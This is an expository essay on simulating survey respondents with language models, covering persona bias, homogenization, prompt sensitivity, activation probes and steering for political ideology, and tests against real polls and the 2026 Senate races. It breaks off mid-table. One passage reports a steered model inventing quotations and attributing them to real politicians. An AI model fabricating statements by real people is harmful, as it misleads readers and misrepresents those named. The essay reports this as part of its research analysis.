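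The reply therefore justifies using simulation to adjust or supplement interviews, as pollsters already do with other models, but not calling a result without interviews a poll. Strength In Numbers emphasizes modelling but still calls a well-conducted poll the only instrument that shows what Americans want from their government. Silver Bulletin applies the same standard to MRP results and keeps them out of its polling averages too.

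Treating personas as respondents also makes the margin of error meaningless. The Public Sentiment Institute, a small pollster, added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. For an evenly split question, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points for 373 respondents and 2.3 points for 487. With a million more agents it would give almost zero, although the number of people interviewed would still be 373.

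Some defenders of simulation accept the distinction. Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that polls and synthetic samples are different tools, and that asking people how they will vote is probably more accurate. In a newer paper, *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues urge researchers to keep to the goal of learning about real people, and they discuss how to validate model output for that purpose.

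Recht's argument also raises problems for conventional polling. In Theory of Computing Report's *Unreal Is Here* (2026), he summarises an essay that he and Leif Weatherby wrote for the *New York Times*. They argue that silicon sampling appeals to pollsters because polling already relies heavily on simulation. Once the media treat polls as election predictions, interviews look like an expensive step that pollsters could drop. Recht also doubts that anyone has satisfactorily explained what a poll measures. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, because "public opinion" can mean either the beliefs that members of a community hold or the answers they give to surveys. Simulated answers may predict both, but they don't fit either definition.

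### Groups as outsiders see them

Online text rarely indicates which group its author belongs to, and when it mentions a group, the author may well be an outsider. A model asked to speak as a member of a group may therefore reproduce what outsiders say about that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) calls this misportrayal and tests for it with 3,200 participants and 16 identities.

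Some of the human answers came from people speaking for their own group, and others from people imitating a group they did not belong to. In the summer of 2023, Wang and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4, the same open-ended questions, with a prompt that named the group. They then used six similarity measures to test which kind of human answer the models' answers resembled more.

This made 24 comparisons per identity for the question of what it is like to have that identity in American society. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, the count was 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. These comparisons are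 not independent tests, because the six measures used the same answers. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and was asked about immigration, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the effect is largest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. For instance, white Americans seldom mention their own race, and other people often discuss non-binary people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or rephrase something positively.

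They also found *flattening*, a loss of variety within groups. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered three of five possible categories. Non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while actual non-binary participants described more varied situations, such as using both "he" and "they".

Prompts can reduce both problems. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though names helped less for White personas. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes word choice more random, added some variety, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as the participants'.

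Better training may help more. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to models trained in the usual way on online text, and exclude training on data that link each text to its writer's identity. Fine-tuning on polls comes close to that kind of training. But they also object that even an accurate simulation would leave the people concerned out of the research. They point to a long history of others speaking for disabled people, including studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind people. They expect this concern to remain after the technical faults are fixed.

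### Subgroups that contradict the total

In a real survey, the answers of men with and without degrees add up to the answers of all men, because they come from the same people. Simulated answers for each group come from separate prompts, so they need not add up. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, call the missing property *structural consistency*.

Suppose a model estimates support for a policy as follows:

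| Persona | Share of all men | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Man without a degree | 65% | 30% |
| Man with a degree | 35% | 60% |
| Man | 100% | 70% |

The first two rows imply that 0.65 × 30% + 0.35 × 60% = 40.5% of men support the policy, but the model's direct answer is 70%. No population shares could produce 70%, because any weighted average of the two subgroups lies between 30% and 60%. At least one of the three estimates must be wrong, and the simulation does not show which.

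Li, Li and Qiu tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two questions from the 2020 ANES. They built 395 personas from sex, race, education and religion, and compared the total responses when they included zero to four of these traits. On abortion, GPT-4's most common answer with up to three traits was that women should always be able to choose. With all four, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the ANES respondents had chosen the first option and 23% the second, so a researcher who added religion to make the personas more realistic would have reported the wrong answer as the most common.

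Defenders can reply that researchers using silicon sampling, as Argyle and colleagues designed it, never ask a model for the total. They simulate narrow groups and add up the results, so the published figures always agree with one another. But this only hides the contradiction, because the total still depends on which traits the researchers chose.

The second problem is *homogenization*, in which simulated people give more uniform answers than the people they stand for, and minority views within a group disappear. If three groups each favor a policy 60/40 and the model always gives the majority answer, the simulated population is unanimous. On abortion, a single answer had more than 95% support in 40% of the real ANES subgroups and 80% of GPT-4's simulated ones. On immigration, the shares were 30% and nearly 100%. The real subgroups averaged only about 16 respondents, and small samples can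 look unanimous by chance, so the true difference is probably larger. By this threshold, the two smaller Llama models were no more unanimous than the ANES on abortion, though their answers still varied less overall.

Homogenization can also hide inconsistency. The simulated totals for immigration looked fairly consistent however many traits the personas had, mainly because nearly every persona gave the same answer.

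Li, Li and Qiu explain homogenization with a short proof. If a share pᵢ of a group holds belief i and the model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, the model matches a random member with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. This probability is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. In a group split 60/40, always giving the majority answer matches a random member 60% of the time, while giving the two answers in 60/40 proportion matches only 52% of the time.

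The proof is correct, but it doesn't describe how models learn to predict text. That training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares. For the same group, the cross-entropy is 0.673 nats if the model predicts 60/40, 0.984 if it predicts 90/10, and infinite if it predicts 100/0. Wang and colleagues also attribute flattening to cross-entropy, so their explanation has the same problem. Later training, which rewards answers that people prefer, seems a likelier cause, and Kang and colleagues chose base models for a similar reason. Safety training can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues found flattening even in a chat model trained on data with moralising replies removed. If later training is responsible, homogenization is a fault of particular models and might be avoidable.

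Li, Li and Qiu suggest "synthetic variation" as a partial remedy. To simulate men, for example, a researcher simulates many narrower groups of men and combines their answers. This can restore some variety, but it can also move the total away from the real one, as the abortion result shows.

### Results that depend on wording, version and date

If a simulation measured opinion, two researchers who described the same people and asked the same question should get similar results. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested this with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, including their politics, and simulated each one 30 times. The personas rated 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and women, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

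The average simulated ratings all lay within one standard deviation of the human averages. But political scientists usually want to know how opinions vary with traits such as age or income, and the simulation did badly at this. Of the regression coefficients that describe these relationships, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The simulated ratings also varied too little, which would mislead anyone using them to choose a sample size. They implied that 33 partisans would be enough to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012, while the human data implied that almost ten times as many were needed.

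Leaving political traits out of the persona greatly increased the errors for parties and other politically charged groups. Bisbee and colleagues also ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to the April ones, but after OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, the coldest ratings became warmer and the warmest became colder, and nobody outside the company could tell why.

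These results come from a model that is now obsolete, but later studies confirm much of the pattern. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found big differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used 66 alternative set-ups to rerun Argyle and colleagues' study of how survey answers relate to one another. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

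Cummins also simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and the grouping of questions. The correlation between the scales was 0.26 in the real answers and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. With GPT-3.5, raising only the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18. But the human benchmark was also noisy. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, close to the simulations' typical error of 0.26. The set-up that most often outperformed the human halves used no personal details, so its success is little evidence that personas help.

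Researchers can easily avoid the change over time by using a fixed model version or an open-weight model that they can keep. The other choices are harder to settle. Polls have the same problem on a smaller scale, as the two-point range at Strength In Numbers shows. Warner's answer is to average predictions from several models and prompts, and he told Silver Bulletin that Electric Twin had outperformed a published academic method this way. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one prompt, but it won't remove an error that all the models share. Researchers need answers from real people to find such an error.

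### Opinions about recent events

A model's training text ends on some date, but pollsters often ask about events from the past week. The text may contain nothing about those events or how people reacted to them. This matters less when opinions follow old loyalties, as with GPT-3's predictions of the 2020 vote. It matters more in a contest like Wisconsin's August 2026 primary, in which several candidates entered or left the race in the last week. Even the real polls missed that result badly. Their final average had Francesca Hong 20 points ahead, and she lost by about one.

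An essay from Harvard's Ash Center, also published on Schneier on Security as *Using AI for Political Polling*, replies that AI agents can look up current information before they answer. Each agent could read the news and social media that its demographic group reads, then take the survey. According to Silver Bulletin, Aaru already gives its agents news that their human counterparts would likely see. The essay adds that AI polling is similar to traditional polling in that both have limited accuracy.

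News in the prompt solves part of the problem by telling the model what happened, but the model can only infer how people responded from how similar people responded to earlier events. This inference works badly when people's reactions break the usual pattern. Natalie Jackson, a pollster at GQR Insights, gave Silver Bulletin the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who in 2024 voted both for Trump and for expanding abortion rights. If the agents are given new polls, the simulation can pick up such reactions, but then it depends on the interviews it was supposed to replace. A fair test would give agents the news up to a given day, withhold all later polls, and compare their answers with a survey taken that week.

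## The case that models encode more about opinions than they say

Simulated answers can be too uniform, contradict one another and change with the wording of a prompt. A model's output could have these faults even if its activations contained better information about the people being simulated. Researchers first looked for such information about legislators, because political scientists already have a good measure of legislators' political positions.

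### Political perspective as a direction in activations

That measure is DW-NOMINATE, which gives every member of the US Congress a position based on their recorded votes. Members who vote together more often tend to be closer together. A fitting procedure chooses the positions that best reproduce the actual votes. Each position has two dimensions. The first usually corresponds to ideology and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), while the second reflects other divisions, such as regional ones.

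In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for the first dimension in three chat models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about seven billion parameters. Their prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written any of the statement. They repeated this for 552 politicians: the president and everyone who served in Congress from 2019 to 2021.

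They used the activations of *attention heads*. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own way of choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. Llama 2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so Kim and colleagues fitted 1,024 separate linear probes to it. If a head's activations for politician i are xᵢ and the politician's DW-NOMINATE score is yᵢ, the fitting procedure looks for the weights θ that minimise

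Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. Kim and colleagues fitted each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

Depending on the model, the best head's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 or 0.86 with the real scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89. Probes fitted to shuffled scores reached about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which supports the idea that these models represent ideology as a direction.

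Party accounts for much of this correlation. Suppose a legislature has two equally large parties that don't overlap on the ideological scale, which is roughly true of the recent US Congress. Scoring members only by their party would give a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Separating the parties perfectly but ranking the members of each party at random would give 0.75. The probes gave members of the same party different scores and still exceeded 0.75, so they must have picked up some differences within parties, but most of what they found could be party membership.

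The politicians' names alone bring up much of this information. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and two newer models and got correlations of 0.83 to 0.88. When Nourji asked the models to spell the politician's name backwards instead of asking for a statement, the best heads still reached 0.68 to 0.77. For 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004, the political prompt gave only 0.42 to 0.67. The age of the data doesn't explain the drop, because US Congresses from the same years scored about 0.80 to 0.87. Nourji's first suggestion is that English training text mentions members of the European Parliament less often.

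The models could therefore have memorised facts about individual politicians without representing ideology in general. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to 400 US news outlets. The prompt now asked for a statement from a news source and started the reply with the outlet's name. The probes' predictions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels of analysts rate articles from left to right. Memorised scores for members of Congress could not have produced this result. The models may well have learned each outlet's slant from their training text, but they seem to represent it along much the same direction as politicians' ideology.

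Kim and colleagues also used the probes for steering. At every token the model generated, they replaced the activations x of the most predictive heads with

x + α σ θ

where θ contains the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. They generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues this way. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched the average of ten human raters.

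Positive values of α made the essays more conservative and negative values made them more liberal. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for Mistral and Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. It also worked for two events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended, including the 2023 strike of US car workers. Steering the middle-to-last layers had almost no effect.

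These experiments show that the direction can influence how political a text sounds, but simulating a voter may depend on something else. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions found with DW-NOMINATE scores and measured the effect on several tasks. The directions transferred well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating voting preferences. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures.

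### Telling a tweet's party from the text

Kim and colleagues did not ask the models where each politician stood, so their results don't show whether the activations contained more information than the models' answers would have. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, compared activations with answers using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party. The model was right 64.4% of the time.

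Tam then fitted a probe to the residual stream at each layer to predict the party. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers, improved quickly up to layer 14, and improved only slightly after that. At layer 18, the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on held-out tweets alone. Tam takes the difference between the probe's predictions and the model's answers as a sign that the model encodes much more partisan information than it outputs.

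The two numbers are on different scales. Accuracy is the share of tweets labeled correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the scores rank the tweets. It is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model assigns two Republican tweets 40% and 30% chances of being Republican, and two Democratic tweets 20% and 10% chances. Both Republican tweets score higher than both Democratic ones, so the AUC is 1. But if the model picks the more likely party for each tweet, it labels all four Democratic, and its accuracy is 50%. A model biased toward answering "Democrat" can therefore have low accuracy even if it ranks the tweets well.

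Roughly converting the probe's AUC to an accuracy allows a fairer comparison with the model's 64%. If the probe's scores formed two bell curves of equal width, one for each party, and each party had written half of the tweets, an AUC of 0.935 would correspond to an accuracy of about 86% at the best cutoff, which is still much higher than the model's.

Tam also attributes the difference to tweets that contain no sign of party, such as the "Happy Festivus" that the Republican senator Rand Paul posts every December, and argues that these lower the accuracy without penalising the probe. They lower both measures, though they lower the AUC less. If a share s of the tweets gives no clue and the rest are perfectly clear, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − s/2 and the highest possible AUC is 1 − s²/2. An accuracy limit of 64.4% would require 71% of the tweets to be uninformative, and no probe could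 then reach an AUC above 0.75. So uninformative tweets can't explain most of the gap.

The probe's training may explain more of the gap. The model had to name the party without any examples, whereas the probe was fitted on many thousands of tweets labelled by party. If those included other tweets by the same person, the probe could learn to recognise individual authors, for instance by learning that people who mention Festivus are Republicans. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test the probe on people whose tweets were not used to fit it. The researcher could also give the model some labelled examples in its prompt.

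Tam's steering experiments test whether the direction affects what the model writes. Tam had the model complete 150 sentences on contested issues while pushing its layer 18 activations toward one party by 15–30% of their size. After "Medicare for All would", the model praised equitable coverage of all Americans when pushed left and wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It attributed the second phrase, along with an estimate of the tax increase, to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, but Tam found no source for the statement.

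The model repeatedly invented quotations, usually attributing them to real people from the appropriate party. When pushed to the left on expanding the Supreme Court, for example, it made up a warning by Barack Obama at an online fundraiser. The direction apparently affects which speakers the model associates with a side, as well as the tone and the argument.

The same example shows that steering did not always change the position as intended. Obama's invented warning took the more conservative view by opposing a larger court, while a push to the right produced a text that called a law for 13 justices constitutional. On repealing Obamacare, pushes in both directions produced arguments against repeal. Deleting the direction did not reliably make the text neutral either. After the deletion, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the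 model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the deletion removes. These examples were selected, so they can't show how often steering succeeded.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction into features. Of the ten features with the largest weights, five had a recognisable partisan theme. One was active on tweets about voting rights and democracy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from Democrats. Another was active on tweets attacking the administration over taxes, immigration and censorship, and its top 30 all came from Republicans. Others were harder to interpret, including one for heated rhetoric from both parties.

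### Reading the opinions of 22 groups

Ball and colleagues used partisan directions to forecast elections, but a position between left and right doesn't show what share of a group would choose each answer to a survey question. Jahanparast and colleagues tried to read those shares from the models' activations for 22 demographic groups on a wide range of topics. Their probes improved alignment with human answers by 52–66% over the models' own outputs.

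According to a machine-written summary of the paper by Jahanparast and colleagues on the website papernotes, they used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Each prompt named a group and then asked a question from a Pew survey. For every layer they fitted a probe that estimates the share of the group choosing option k as

share of option k = exp(θₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ·x)

Here x is the list of 4,096 activations in the residual stream, and each option has its own list of weights θ. The formula is the softmax function again, applied to one weighted sum per option. A question with three options needs 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, far fewer than the billions of parameters in the model. Two-option and three-option questions had separate probes.

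They used 70% of the data to fit the probes, 10% to choose the settings, and 20% to test them on new questions. This test is harder than leaving out a single group, because the probes were fit without anyone's answers to the test questions.

Each set of weights belongs to an option's position in the list, and the first option might be "more spending" in one question and "oppose" in another. The probe therefore has to find something in the activations that corresponds, in the same way across questions, to how popular the first option is with the given group on the given question, rather than simply learning that Democrats like public spending.

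The summary gives these reductions in Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real answers, compared with the models' token probabilities:

| Model | Questions with two options | Questions with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 71% |

The paper's headline range of 52–66% matches the results for Llama, while Vicuna improved by more. The improvement appeared with all three kinds of persona prompt that Santurkar and colleagues introduced. Non-linear probes gave almost the same results as linear ones.

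These large reductions may partly reflect the measure. Kullback-Leibler divergence penalizes overconfident token probabilities so heavily that a probe could score well just by making the distributions flatter. A probe can also learn general facts about surveys from its training questions, such as how rarely real groups are unanimous.

Robbani tested whether overconfidence alone explains the gap in Mistral-7B. For groups defined by age and party, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the real ones was 0.300. Flattening the model's distributions by adjusting the temperature reduced the distance only to 0.298. Reading the activations with a probe reduced it to 0.211, but using other groups' real answers to the same question worked even better.

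So flattening isn't enough, but Robbani's check doesn't rule out another simple correction. A model may favour the letter A whatever the question is. A temperature can't remove this bias, but a probe can, even if it learns nothing about opinions. To find out how much this matters, a researcher could correct the token probabilities with one temperature and a fixed adjustment for each letter, both fitted on the probe's training questions. Any advantage the probe still had would have to come from something more specific.

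### Comparing probes with fine-tuning

The same survey data could also be used to fine-tune the model itself. Jahanparast and colleagues found that their probes gave an improvement competitive with fine-tuning, using nearly 300 times less computation. Fitting a probe requires running the model once on each prompt, saving the activations, and then fitting only a few thousand weights. Fine-tuning repeatedly runs the prompts through the whole model and traces the errors back through its layers.

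The fine-tuning in this comparison was LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to the summary of the paper by Jahanparast and colleagues, the probes achieved at least 85% of LoRA's gain. The probes could not add knowledge to the model, because its parameters stayed fixed. If they still get most of the benefit, fine-tuning on surveys may mainly teach a model to express information it already has.

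That reading is plausible, but the probe and the fine-tuned model learned from the same survey answers, so both could have picked up the same regularities from them. We can't tell from their similar gains how much came from the model's earlier training and how much from the surveys.

A fine-tuned model can still write text and answer questions in other formats, whereas a probe gives only a distribution for questions with the number of options it was fitted on, and using it requires access to the model's activations. Both methods need real survey results, so neither helps a researcher who has no data on any comparable question.

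### From the middle layers to the unembedding

Jahanparast and colleagues found that knowledge of opinions emerges rapidly in the middle layers. According to the summary, probe accuracy rises most steeply around layers 10 to 15 of 32 and then stays level. Tam's probes for party levelled off at a similar depth, and Kim and colleagues found many of their best attention heads between layers 10 and 20. The early layers presumably have to represent what the question means and which group it concerns before useful information about the answer can appear.

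Probe accuracy levelled off after layer 15, and a probe on the last layer was as accurate as the best one from the middle layers, so the information the probes used was still in the residual stream when it reached the unembedding. Jahanparast and colleagues therefore identify the unembedding as the source of the difference between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

To test this, Jahanparast and colleagues retrained only the unembedding on survey data. According to papernotes' summary of their work, this reduced the divergence between Llama's own answers and people's real answers by 61.8% for questions with two options and by 46.4% for questions with three. The probes had reduced it by 66% and 52%. Retraining the unembedding also gave 75–78% of the gain from LoRA.

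This test adds less than it seems to, because a retrained unembedding is almost the same as a probe on the last layer. Both compute a weighted sum of the final activations for each option, apply a softmax, and learn their weights from survey answers. If a probe on the last layer works, a retrained unembedding will almost certainly work too. The earlier finding, that nothing the probes need is lost between layer 15 and the last layer, is more informative.

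Whether the unembedding is at fault is partly a matter of description. If a residual stream held only two numbers, a rough guess about the answer and a much better one, the unembedding might use only the rough guess. A researcher could correct the output equally well by retraining the unembedding to use the better guess or by retraining an earlier layer to overwrite the rough guess with the better one. The experiment therefore shows that changing the unembedding is enough to correct the output, but not that the unembedding is the component that went wrong.

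Another reason the original unembedding might produce poor answer distributions is that its weights for the letters A, B and C have to work in every kind of text. Many of the multiple-choice questions in that text probably come from tests with one right answer, where it makes sense to concentrate the probability on one letter. In a survey, the researcher wants the same three scores to show how a population divides, and ordinary training doesn't require this.

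### Changing the answers through group features

Jahanparast and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the attention heads to find out which components add information about demographic groups to the residual stream. They found features that selectively encode particular groups, and manipulating these features changed the model's answers.

According to a summary on papernotes, Jahanparast and colleagues selected features using the model's activations at the words that named the group. They combined the activations of all the heads in a layer and rewrote them with a dictionary of 2,048 features, of which at most 100 could be active at once. Then they measured how well each feature's activity indicated that the prompt mentioned a given group. In layers 10 to 16, some features came close to a perfect F1 score of 1.

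Such a feature might only register a name. It isn't surprising that something in the model distinguishes the Northeast from the South at the word "Northeast", and this alone doesn't show that the feature encodes what people there think. The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it measures the effect on survey answers.

For a prompt about people in the South, for example, Jahanparast and colleagues switched off the features for the South and inserted amplified ones for the Northeast. They compared the steered answers with those the model gives when the prompt itself says "Northeast". The improvement ratio is

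1 − (distance from the steered answers to the Northeast answers ÷ distance from the original answers to the Northeast answers)

with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. A ratio of 1 means that changing the features had the same effect as changing the group in the prompt, and 0 means that it brought the answers no closer.

The ratio averaged 0.44 over 17 changes of group but varied widely. Changing people with less than a high school education into college graduates gave 0.94, and changing an income below $30,000 into one above $100,000 gave 0.89. Turning Protestants into atheists gave 0.63, while the reverse gave 0.37. The test left out ideological groups because too few features were selective enough for them. This doesn't conflict with Kim and colleagues' accurate predictions of legislators' ideology, since a direction can separate liberals from conservatives even if no single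 feature is active for only one of them.

As the formula shows, the target in this test is the model's own answer for the other group, not real people's answers. A ratio of 0.94 means that the features control nearly all of the difference between the model's answers for two levels of education. If the model exaggerates that difference or gets it wrong, successful steering reproduces the error. The experiment is therefore evidence that group features affect the output, but it does not show whether the more accurate information found by the probes also does.

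### From hidden facts to hidden opinions

The idea that a model's activations can be more accurate than its answers comes from research on factual knowledge. A model may repeat a common misconception even though its activations distinguish the true statement from the false one. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* describes how researchers fit probes to tell true statements from false ones, and urges caution in interpreting their results.

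One of the best-known methods, by Burns and colleagues, works without labels for which statements are true. It uses pairs of contradictory statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and searches for a direction that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to one. Li and colleagues later used probes for truthfulness to steer models as the models generated text. Kim and colleagues adapted this steering method to target ideology instead of truthfulness.

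Jahanparast and colleagues carry the idea over from facts to opinions. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the probe has access only to the activations.
2. On questions left out of the fitting, the probe's estimates are closer to real people's answers than the model's own answers are.
3. The activations must therefore contain information about opinions that the answers don't express.
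4. The model learned this information from its training text, so it knows more about opinions than it says.

Experiments have established the first two steps for the models tested, and Robbani found the same kind of advantage in Mistral-7B with different groups. The third step is harder to establish for opinions than for facts. Burns and colleagues could work without labels because contradictory statements can't both be true. No similar rule determines how many Catholics support a policy, so an opinion probe has to be fitted to survey results, and part of its accuracy may come from them.

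The activations also represent the wording of the question, and a probe could use that wording to predict answers. Suppose the training surveys contain many questions about whether something is a serious problem, and most people say yes. A probe could learn to recognise such questions and predict a large majority for a new one. Its information about opinions would then come from the surveys, and the model would only help it interpret the question. Fitting the same kind of probe to a much simpler text encoder would show how well this method predicts answers. If the language model's activations gave clearly better predictions, the case that the model encodes knowledge about opinions would be stronger.

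The word "knows" in the last step can mean that a simple calculation can extract the information from the model's activations, or that the model also uses that information when it answers. The probes' accuracy is evidence only for the first meaning.

"Says" is also ambiguous. Jahanparast and colleagues compared their probes with the probabilities of the answer letters, but models can often report a distribution more accurately in words, as Meister and colleagues found when they asked for percentages. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests a modified persona method called PPA on 100 survey questions, with 100 personas per question matched to Pew respondents. PPA made the simulated answers more accurate in all four models tested. In two open models, it also moved the pooled answers toward the distribution that the same model gave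 when asked to describe it. So at least some of the information missing from a model's ordinary simulated answers can be obtained by prompting it differently, without access to its activations.

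## How closely simulated answers match real surveys and votes

Many simulation studies use Pew Research Center polls as their benchmark, and in September 2026 Pew published its own test of the method. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) examines surveys of *digital twins*, personas that each represent one person and usually include a detailed profile. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

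The report's chapter on accuracy, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Homogenization could produce both errors. If a model gave every member of a group that group's most common answer, real support of 45% in one group and 55% in another would become 0% and 100%, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Real support of 55% and 75% would become 100% in both groups, so support would look universal and the 20-point difference would disappear. Real models are less extreme, but a weaker tendency to favor the majority answer has the same two effects.

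The Pew Research Center also shares the objection that even an accurate simulation would not be a poll. In an earlier explanation of its methods, it described asking real people as a core philosophical point of polling.

### Totals, subgroups and individuals

A simulation can match a national total, the answers of each subgroup, or the answers of particular people, and success at one of these says little about the others. Take a made-up electorate, half young and half old, in which 70% of the young and 30% of the old support a policy. Total support is 50%. Here are four ways of simulating it:

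| Simulation | Young | Old | Total | Individuals predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct odds for each group | 70% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Exaggerated odds | 85% | 15% | 50% | 64% |
| Majority answer for each group | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% |

All four simulations get the total exactly right because their errors among the young and the old cancel out, so checking only the total wouldn't distinguish them. The simulation that is most accurate on individuals is the least accurate on subgroups, with an error of 30 points in each. High accuracy on individual votes, such as the 85–89% that Argyle and colleagues reported, therefore doesn't guarantee that simulated groups split their votes as the real ones do.

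Errors do cancel like this in practice. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published a series of tests of synthetic samples. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the first test, from 2025, came within four percentage points of the real totals on frequently asked political questions, but the error averaged 10 points in subgroups and could reach 30 in the smallest. *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, a report by Morris for Verasight, found average errors of between 4 and 23 points depending on the model. The models in all these tests are now old.

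Some of the subgroup error comes from sampling error in the human survey. If a subgroup has 50 respondents who split about evenly, its result has a standard error of 7 points, and even a perfect simulation would miss it by 5 to 6 points on average. Sampling error of that size can explain a good part of an average miss of 10 points, but little of a 30-point miss.

A comparison with a simple baseline is more informative than the raw error. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) tested three leading models on ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the persona prompts described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models predicted the groups' answers less accurately than a baseline that gave every group the survey's average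 answer.

That baseline uses the real average, which a simulation doesn't have. A model could therefore do worse than the baseline even if it estimated the difference between groups exactly. If real support is 40% in one group and 60% in another, the baseline gives 50% for both and is off by 10 points each time. A model that estimated 55% and 75% would be off by 15 points each time, despite getting the 20-point difference right. A pollster who knew the real average could correct both estimates by subtracting 15 points.

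Ratto's other findings make this charitable explanation unlikely. Depending on the topic, the models either understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased real differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. The models also disagreed with one another, sometimes misrepresenting the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction for one topic or model would often be wrong for another.

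Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This weakens one of the main arguments for simulation, that it could fill in for people whom polls fail to reach. Shor, Kennedy and Austin also found, in their comparison of 18 models, that performance fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, and that reordering the facts in a persona could move the total by ten points or more.

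### The 2026 midterm elections

Tests on old surveys and elections can favour the models, because the training text may include the results. The US midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a cleaner test. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns fixed their predictions for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before election day. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed population table calibrated to the 2024 election result and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, a current model, then estimated each persona's probability of voting for each side.

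The error in the margin between the two parties was measured as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across races. RMSE gives large misses more weight than a plain average would. The comparison used polling averages from the same day and preliminary election returns.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
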